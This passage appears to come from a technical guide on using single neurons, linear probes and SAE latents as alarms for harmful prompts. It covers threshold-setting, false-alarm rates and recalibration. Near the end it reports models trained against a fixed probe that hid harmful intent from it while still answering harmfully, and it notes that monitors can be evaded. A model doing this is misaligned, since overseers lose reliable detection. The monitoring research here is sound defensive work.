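$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the controls lower the probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A neuron that lowers it by 0.009 then has a score of 4, which is very unlikely for a neuron with no special role. The researchers also corrected for the number of neurons they tested.

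For typed requests, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, or less than 0.01% of the total. The first round found only 38% to 78% of them. For images, the researchers paired 2,417 harmful pictures, mostly real photographs, with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. This search covered one more kind of unit than the text search but found only 0 to 9 neurons per model.

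The table shows six of the ten models. The last two columns come from a separate test with 472 harmful requests. The typed instruction was again the neutral one, and the image either showed a related scene or contained the request in writing.

| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Refused, harmful scene | Refused, written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3% | 72.3% |
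| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4% | 61.7% |

The two zeros have different explanations. GLM refused only 5.7% of the pictures used in the search, so there was hardly any behaviour to trace. Gemma refused more than 90% of them, yet no neuron passed the causal check. Gemma must be using information about the harm in these pictures, but that information doesn't seem to be concentrated in a few neurons.

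The image neurons that passed were poor candidates for an alarm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had only one. Replacing its activation lowered refusals by 40 percentage points on new pictures from the same collection, but did not lower them on pictures from other sources. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in the collection, so the neuron may respond to something peculiar to that dataset. The neuron is also a coordinate of an MLP layer's output, which has no natural axes. The text neurons generalised better. Their effect was smaller on requests from a new source, but it had the same direction in all ten models.

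All ten models refused written requests more often than scenes, with rates of 61.7% to 100% for written requests and 10.4% to 93.4% for scenes. Li, Zhang and colleagues think that the models read the words in the image and then process them much like typed text. But the two versions differ in more than medium, because a written request states exactly what the user wants, while a scene may leave it unclear. The researchers also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as typed text, which favours higher refusal rates for the written version.

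The text neurons also matter for pictures, since replacing their activations lowered refusals of harmful scenes by about 20 points on average. An alarm built on one of them might therefore catch some harmful pictures, especially those containing words. Nobody has measured how many, because the study tested how the neurons affect refusals, not how well they detect harmful pictures.

### How many directions carry the difference

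Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for information spread across many neurons. They found the $k$ directions in activation space that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, removed the part of each activation vector along those directions, and measured how much the refusal rate changed. They concluded that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50. The detailed results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points:

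| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The text effect levels off after five directions are removed, while the image effect grows up to 50. But removing random directions also does more damage as their number rises. After subtracting that damage, the image effect is 25 points for one direction, 22 for five and 28 for 50, which shows little sign of a trend. The text effect is so small throughout that five directions can't be the whole basis of the model's refusals. In three other models, the image effect grew by 9 to 35 points between five and 50 directions, but those tests didn't include a comparison with random directions.

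The count of directions is therefore much weaker evidence than the count of neurons. A few directions, each combining many neurons, may still carry much of the information about harmful pictures. A linear probe could then find what a search through single neurons misses.

### Why other studies find more sharing

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a different method and got nearly the opposite result. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, they report that 70% to 80% of the safety neurons in a Qwen model are the same for harmful images and harmful text.

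They defined a safety neuron by its activity. They multiplied each neuron's average activation by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, took the top 3% of each layer on harmful inputs, and dropped any neuron also in the top 3% on harmless ones. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, this starts with 300 candidates, more than the other study found in any whole model. They confirmed that the neurons affect safety as a group but didn't test them one at a time. Two large groups can overlap heavily even if the few neurons in each that influence refusals are different.

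The choice of harmless inputs could also have inflated the overlap. The harmful inputs came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from another, so a neuron that responds to the first benchmark's style could count as a safety neuron for both images and text. An auditor who reads that a model has "shared safety neurons" should therefore check how the researchers chose those neurons.

The overlap also varied with language. With the same definition, it was about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, but only 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. The model's behaviour varied too, with unsafe answers to 14% of harmful pictures paired with English text and 45% of those paired with Russian text.

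Some of the neurons seem to work across languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) separates neurons that a language shares with English from neurons specific to that language, and finds that refusals depend disproportionately on the shared ones. *Safety Kernel* (2026) takes the neurons common to every language tested, which form a small set. In *One Anchor for All* (2026), Shi, Shen and colleagues require a neuron to respond to both images and text, in English and in at least one other language. An auditor who tests only English prompts can't tell whether a unit is shared with other languages.

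### Harmful requests and harmful responses

Even a unit that detects harm in every language and medium might be a poor predictor of the model's response. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in activation space for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how the model classified the instruction. They add in a post about the work that a model may refuse an instruction it internally represents as harmless.

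Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, measured how much this matters for monitoring. They studied probes that combine many activations, so the problem is not limited to single units. In the main comparison, they gave models from four families the same kinds of request and labelled each case for whether the request was harmful and, separately, whether the response was unsafe. They compared the probe with a judge, a separate language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The probe read only the target model's activations, while the judge of responses could read the response.

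| What the detector should find | Probe AUROC | Best judge AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.98 | 0.965 | +0.018 |
| Unsafe response | 0.83 | 0.842 | −0.010 |

The differences are too small and uncertain to show that either detector is better. The researchers picked the best type of probe and the best judge after seeing the results, and item numbers in some prompts were correlated with the labels. The fall in the probe's score from 0.98 to 0.83 is more informative, because an auditor who validated this probe on harmful requests would have greatly overestimated how well it predicts unsafe responses.

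In a follow-up, Li, Yang and colleagues trained a new probe directly on whether the response was unsafe, and it did much better. The probe read one fixed layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They also made the item numbers constant and kept requests the probe had trained on out of the test data. The table gives the probe's AUROC for unsafe responses.

| Model | All requests | Harmful requests only | Unsafe responses per 1,000 requests |
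|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.973 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.889 | 0.850 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.899 | 0.810 | 174 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.938 | 0.898 | 52 |

The column for harmful requests best tests whether a probe detects unsafe responses rather than harmful requests. A probe that could only tell harmful requests from harmless ones would score about 0.5 there. In one case, a user asked Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and Llama refused. Both probes scored the prompt correctly: the probe for harmful requests gave it 0.998, and the probe for unsafe responses gave it 0.069.

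The activations therefore did contain information about the coming response, and the earlier probe had learned a different label. But the new scores are based on few unsafe responses, and the 95% interval for Qwen3-8B runs from 0.81 to 0.95. The labels also came from other language models, which may share errors, and the researchers didn't test the new probe on responses to requests from another source. The results also don't show that any single neuron could replace the probe.

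### One unit with three possible labels

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and records whether one neuron is active.

| Request | Response | Cases | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 450 | 440 |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | 50 | 30 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 20 | 15 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 480 | 5 |

The same activations give very different results depending on what the auditor counts as a positive case:

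| Positive case | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 94% | 4% | 96% | 0.95 |
| Refusal | 97% | 7% | 93% | 0.95 |
| Unsafe answer | 60% | 48% | 6% | 0.56 |
| Unsafe answer, harmful requests only | 60% | 98% | 6% | 0.31 |

The neuron is excellent at detecting harmful requests, but it misses 20 of the 50 unsafe answers, and when it activates, the answer is safe 94% of the time. Among harmful requests, it predicts unsafe answers worse than chance because it is active less often when the model complies than when the model refuses. This could easily happen in practice if the model complies partly because it has failed to detect the harm.

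The first two rows of results are almost the same, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the neuron stands for harmful requests or for refusals. Only the 50 harmful requests that the model answered and the 20 harmless ones that it refused can separate the two. Li, Zhang and colleagues discarded both kinds of case in the screening step of their search. They labelled cases by what the model did, which is right in principle, but the model had refused every harmful request they kept and answered every harmless one. The evidence tying the neurons to refusal comes from their later causal check.

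### Labelling the test set

Labelling responses is harder than labelling requests. Many researchers count a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", but this can mislead. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of Gemma's text neurons on 200 requests from a new source, refusals fell by 23.5 points when counted by matching phrases, but by only 2 points when judged by a language model. On those requests, the neurons mostly affected how Gemma worded its refusals. On another 472 requests, the two counts fell by nearly the same amount, so we can't assume the neurons always work this way.

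Judges can also disagree. Li, Yang and colleagues compared three judges on a model's responses to users who pressed it to agree with them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two general-purpose models agreed with each other at 0.80, but a specialised safety classifier agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. Disagreement this large means the judges are applying different definitions of the behaviour, though agreement wouldn't prove that a label is right.

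Even with correct labels, a detector can learn something that merely accompanies the harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Simple methods that count short word sequences performed about as well as the probes. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes*, the length of Llama's response predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995. In another case, a software fault had filled some examples with placeholder text, and a probe could score perfectly by detecting the placeholders.

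More training data doesn't always fix a probe that fails on inputs whose form differs from its original training data. The probes for harmful requests in *Latent Safety Probes* performed near chance on requests that mixed English with another language. Retraining them on ten languages lowered the average AUROC by 0.006.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems when building the test set:

1. Define the behaviour as something the model does, such as "gives usable instructions for making a weapon", and decide in advance how to label partial answers.
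2. Run the model and label its full response. Use at least two judges of different kinds, and have people read the cases on which they disagree.
3. Label the request separately, and keep all four combinations of harmful or harmless request and safe or unsafe response. Record refusals too.
4. Make several versions of each request. Translate it, mix two languages, rephrase it without the obvious trigger words, write it in an image and depict it in a picture. Label the response to each version afresh, because the model may refuse one and answer another.
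5. Pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording, format and length, such as "kill the hostage" with "kill the process".
6. If any of the data will be used to choose the unit or its threshold, keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split.
7. Report the results for each language and medium separately, and for harmful requests alone.

In the last step, estimating a recall near 50% to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 unsafe responses. If the model gives unsafe answers to one harmful request in ten, the auditor needs about 1,000 harmful requests for each form, or 5,000 for five forms. An auditor who can't run that many should test fewer forms and treat the unit as untested on the rest.

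## Setting the alarm threshold and comparing it with other detectors

Once a neuron has passed all the earlier tests, the auditor can use it as an alarm by choosing a threshold and flagging every prompt on which its activation exceeds that threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless prompts. When real cases are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

### False alarms when harm is rare

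Take a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and an alarm with a recall of 95%. (These figures are invented.) The alarm catches 950 of the harmful prompts and misses 50. The share of its alarms that are real depends on its false-alarm rate on the other 999,000 prompts:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 100,850 | 0.9% |
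| 1% | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,949 | 48.7% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the prompts is harmful, and the alarm has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A balanced test set can hide this problem. If half of the test prompts are harmful, an alarm with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 90%. On the million prompts above, the same alarm has a precision below 1%.

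The three rows describe alarms of very different quality, because they all have the same recall. An auditor with only one neuron usually has to give up recall to get fewer false alarms. Suppose the neuron offers these choices, again with invented figures:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 50 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
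| Medium | 80% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33% |

Moving from the low threshold to the medium one avoids 89,910 false alarms but misses 150 more harmful prompts. This is worthwhile if a miss is less bad than about 600 false alarms. Moving from medium to high is worthwhile only if a miss is less bad than about 30. The auditor therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the harm each kind of error does before choosing a threshold. With a very high threshold, an alarm can be nearly always right but hardly ever go off. This may be true of the curve detectors, whose strong activations were reliable but rare.

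### Why AUROC hides the trade

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so two neurons with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a useful threshold. For example, neuron A might score 80% of harmful prompts above every harmless one, while its scores for the remaining 20% are distributed like those of harmless prompts. Neuron B might score every harmful prompt above 80% of the harmless ones, with scores distributed like those of the other 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, A catches about 80% of the harmful prompts and B catches only 5%.

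Real monitors show similar gaps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that combine many activations, sometimes together with features of the text. One monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those inputs when its threshold was meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. Some of the misses occurred because Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold and so had to set it cautiously high, which resulted in an actual false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

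In another test, the monitor had to predict whether an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools) would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. An operator who saw only the AUROC would have expected a useful alarm. The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold applies to cases that the agent attempted ten times.

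Improving AUROC can make an alarm worse. In an exploratory experiment, Gao trained a monitor to perform well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms became rarer. The method isn't reliable, though, since a version aimed at 5% lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

### How many harmless prompts a threshold needs

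To limit false alarms, the auditor sets the threshold using harmless prompts. The simplest rule is to run $m$ of them and use the highest activation as the threshold. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is $\alpha$, the chance that none of the $m$ prompts exceeds it is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, the auditor therefore needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

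| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Harmless prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and they give fragile thresholds because one odd prompt can push the highest activation far above the rest. With more prompts, the auditor can safely set the threshold at a lower score. In a test with 372 harmless cases, Gao could use the 12th highest score for the 5% limit. The prompts also have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one request count as one prompt.

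Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, so Gao could not set a threshold for either a 5% or a 10% limit on false alarms. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, and reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts the alarm is used on resemble those used to set its threshold. In the agent test, thresholds set for a 10% limit on false alarms produced rates of 18.7% and 20%. If the two sets of cases were alike, a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so they almost certainly differed.

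### From tokens to prompts and tasks

A neuron produces an activation for every token, so the auditor also needs a rule for combining these into one score per prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on ten consecutive tokens of a harmful passage and zero elsewhere. The average is 2.5 in a prompt of 20 tokens but only 0.05 in a prompt of 1,000. The maximum is 5 in both, but a harmless prompt with a single stray activation of 5 gets the same score. A compromise is to average over every run of ten tokens and keep the highest average, which is 5 for the harmful passage and 0.5 for the stray activation.

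In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts raised costs more than tenfold, so they instead changed how the probes combine information across tokens. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

Every extra check is also another chance of a false alarm. If each check on a harmless task has a false-alarm rate of $p$, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

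$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over 20. At a rate of 0.1% per token, the same calculation gives a 63% chance that a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off the alarm. Activations on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the auditor can't work it out from the rate per token. The auditor should measure false alarms per unit a reviewer handles, such as a prompt, a conversation or a whole task.

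### The sentiment neuron

One neuron can occasionally do almost as well as all the neurons in its layer together. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gives the classic example. It describes a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in order and keeps updating a fixed list of numbers. This network had 4,096 of these numbers, called units, and learned only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews.

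One unit stood out among those used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its final values formed two clearly separate groups, one for each kind of review.

| Classifier | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| One unit and a threshold | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| A strong classifier based on short word sequences | 91.87% |

The other 4,095 units added only 0.58 percentage points. The unit also had a causal role, since fixing its value made the network write mostly positive or mostly negative reviews.

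Training only on reviews, where sentiment affects a large share of the words, probably helped the network develop a single neuron for sentiment. A rare kind of harm in a general collection of text is much less likely to have its own neuron.

The network also did less well outside its training domain. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, a classifier using all its units reached 95.22% accuracy, compared with 95.64% for a simple classifier of word sequences. Training on the whole dataset instead of about ten labelled examples barely helped. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had never learned about subjects such as hospitality and location, which product reviews don't mention.

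Even 92.3% accuracy isn't enough for detecting something rare. If the error rate were the same for positive and negative reviews, and only one review in a thousand were negative, about 1.2% of the reviews flagged as negative would really be negative.

### Adding more neurons

An auditor can often improve on one neuron by adding a few others, as with the three neurons whose sum picked out "social security". But using many neurons doesn't guarantee a good alarm. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a classifier that reads 1,500 neurons at the end of the prompt and predicts whether the response will be harmful. Other experiments had linked these neurons to safety. After training on one benchmark, the classifier had an average accuracy of 79.4% on the others. If its error rate were the same for harmful and harmless cases, it would raise more than 200,000 false alarms in the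 million-prompt example.

A linear probe that reads a set of neurons can give all its weight to one of them, so with the best possible weights it does at least as well as the best single neuron. But the auditor has to estimate the weights from examples, and a probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental patterns in its training data. With a single neuron, the auditor fits only a threshold, so the neuron can do better on new data, especially if labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

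### SAE latents against ordinary probes

SAE latents might combine the advantages of both, because each one is supposed to represent a single concept and the auditor needs to choose only a few. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they used validation data (examples set aside for choosing between methods) to pick the best of several ordinary probes. They then repeated the selection with probes based on SAE latents added to the options, and checked whether the chosen probe did better on new test data.

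With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce or one class was rare. Ordinary probes generally did better than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong or the test prompts took a different form.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Another latent had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human text, but it was detecting punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

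A single latent did have an advantage in one case. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, one latent that responds to ungrammatical text did better than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels, likely because the probe had learned some of the labelling errors. But the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set.

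Kantamneni and colleagues also show how easily an unequal comparison can favour a new method. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when both could. So an auditor who compares a neuron with a probe should use the same tokens for both and choose their settings on the same data.

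### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi et al., 2026) reports that one neuron separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as a dedicated classifier, with an AUROC of 0.969 against 0.975. The paper evaluated the neuron's alarms at a threshold chosen to be optimal. The neuron may perform worse in real use, where an auditor has to fix the threshold in advance and harmless prompts may be harder to distinguish from harmful ones than those in a benchmark.

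Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared detectors under harder conditions. They tested 15 language models on 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to sound less harmful and 536 harmless prompts reworded to sound more harmful. Their baseline detector was the model's own refusal. A typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. They then set every other detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

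The table gives medians over the 15 models. The probes and the first two text classifiers were trained on the same 4,000 examples. Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, used only 200 examples in the version shown here.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The reply | – | 32.1% |
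| Word-count classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the request | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | Activations at the end of the request | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | Text | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 0.779 | 43.9% |

The linear probe and Llama Guard 3 have nearly identical AUROCs, but Llama Guard 3 catches eight percentage points more. Latent Guard catches the most but has a lower AUROC than either. On ordinary test prompts, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even the word-count classifier scored at least 0.96. An auditor could have learned almost nothing from those scores about how the detectors would rank on the harder prompts.

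Latent Guard's lead has a drawback, because activations just before the reply largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. When Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered, each model's score tended to follow its own decision. A monitor like this can detect when a model nearly refused, but it can't catch a request the model is entirely willing to answer, which is the kind an auditor most needs to catch. Scores taken at the end of the request depended much less on the model's decision, but the probes there did no better than text classifiers trained on the same examples.

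The size of the lead is also uncertain. The median improvement within a model was only seven points, which is smaller than the gap in the table because the table's gap is the difference between two medians. The researchers also counted refusals by matching phrases, so they missed some. When they audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals in different words.

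Mishra and colleagues didn't test single neurons, so their results don't show where one would rank, but they do provide a baseline. A neuron that catches less than a third of these prompts at the same false-alarm rate adds little beyond recording whether the model refused. An auditor should also compare the neuron with a classifier of the text, since the text contains everything the model has read.

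Text classifiers can be fragile too. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares several of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One, ShieldGemma, caught 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but 15% to 31% when the harmless prompts merely sounded dangerous. Another, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in both conditions, although it may do worse on other data.

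The main advantage of reading activations is speed. In the same tests, a text classifier took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, while a probe added about 4 milliseconds to the model's existing computation. Reading a single neuron should take even less time. This could justify using a somewhat weaker detector, particularly if a more accurate method checks its alarms.

### What further training does to an alarm

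A threshold is valid only for the model version the auditor set it on. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change what activates a neuron, just as attention heads can change roles during the original training. A feature can also move to a new direction while a neuron's weights stay almost the same.

Suppose a neuron's weights point along a feature's direction, so that the fully active feature gives a reading of 1, and the alarm threshold is 0.6. If fine-tuning turns the feature's direction by 60 degrees, the reading falls to cos 60° = 0.5 and the alarm doesn't go off. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would restore recall, but would also cause more false alarms from anything else that activates the neuron. If the direction turns by 90 degrees, the reading falls to 0 and no threshold will work. The auditor can fit a new linear probe along the new direction,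 but a neuron's weights are part of the model, so the auditor can only change its threshold or choose a different neuron.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides evidence that directions move in this way. It trained models to make their activations look harmless or honest to a probe. When the probe was kept fixed, the models soon satisfied it completely by moving their activations across its boundary, but they went on giving harmful answers. Their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

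When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the models gave far fewer harmful answers, and in a separate experiment, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. The probes' AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. The information was still there, but an auditor had to fit a new probe to find it. This is encouraging, but the test examples resembled the training examples, and an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't show how well a probe works at a low false-alarm rate.

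This finding is relevant to the dispute over whether developers should ever train against interpretability tools. Critics worry that a model will learn to evade the tool while continuing to misbehave, which would also ruin the tool for auditing. The results with fixed probes support that worry, but the results with updated probes suggest that such training can improve behaviour and leave the information readable, at least for these models and methods. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for testing.

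This kind of training could also silence an alarm for a less worrying reason. The models trained against updated harmfulness probes almost never refused openly. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A neuron that tracks refusals might well stay inactive on such a request, even though the model has done nothing harmful.

### How developers use internal monitors

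Developers already use monitors that read activations, usually together with other safeguards. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their research informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The probes screen for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work, so the researchers gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts when choosing thresholds.

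They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. A language model classifies the prompts in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the uncertainty was large. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

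In the million-prompt example, suppose a neuron catches 950 harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a language model then checks all 10,940 alarms. If the language model has a recall of 90% and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, 855 harmful and about 100 harmless prompts remain, so precision rises from 9% to about 90%. But the harmless prompts that triggered false alarms are probably harder to classify than average. If the language model wrongly confirms 10% of them, precision is only 46%. A second check also can't recover the 50 harmful prompts the neuron missed, so the first-stage threshold should be fairly low.

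Anthropic also monitors conversations by asking the model to assess each one right after it responds, without reading activations. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, which may itself miss some harm.

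One reason to want internal monitors anyway is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which he says makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations. Tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

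The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Determined adversaries can sometimes evade monitors of internal activity. None of the monitors described here relies on a single neuron.

### When to recalibrate

The auditor should test the alarm again whenever the developers change the model's weights, before they release the new version. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that work with one model and one policy, and leaves open whether they transfer to other deployed systems. A neuron is at least as specific to its model as a probe. The auditor should first set a new threshold at the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and measure recall. If recall is close to its old level, the new threshold is enough, but if it has dropped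 sharply, the auditor needs a different unit or a probe. An alarm for harmful responses also needs new labels, since the updated model may refuse requests that the old one answered.

A threshold can become wrong when the kinds of prompts change, even if the model stays the same. The new prompts might be in another language, contain longer documents or come from a new group of users. When Mishra and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words in them, the probe caught far more harmful prompts than refusal did. But it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts that resembled attempts to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 4% for refusal. The calibration set should therefore contain every kind of difficult harmless prompt likely to occur in use, in realistic proportions.

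The threshold may also need to change when harmful prompts become more or less common. If only 100 of the million prompts are harmful instead of 1,000, an alarm with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a precision of about 9% instead of 49%. Reviewers then spend most of their time on harmless prompts, even though the alarm's recall and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

Between these tests, a change in the number of alarms gives an early warning. The alarm in the original example should go off about 1,949 times per million prompts, and chance would rarely move that by more than about 100. A rise to 3,000 could mean more harm or more false alarms, and reviewing a sample of the alarms would show which. A fall is harder to interpret, because harm may have become rarer or the neuron may have stopped responding to it.

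To tell these apart, the auditor can regularly run 100 known harmful prompts through the model. If recall is still 95%, the alarm should miss about five of them, and it would miss 11 or more only about 1% of the time. The developers have to keep these prompts out of the model's training data, or the neuron may keep responding to them after it has stopped responding to new harmful prompts.
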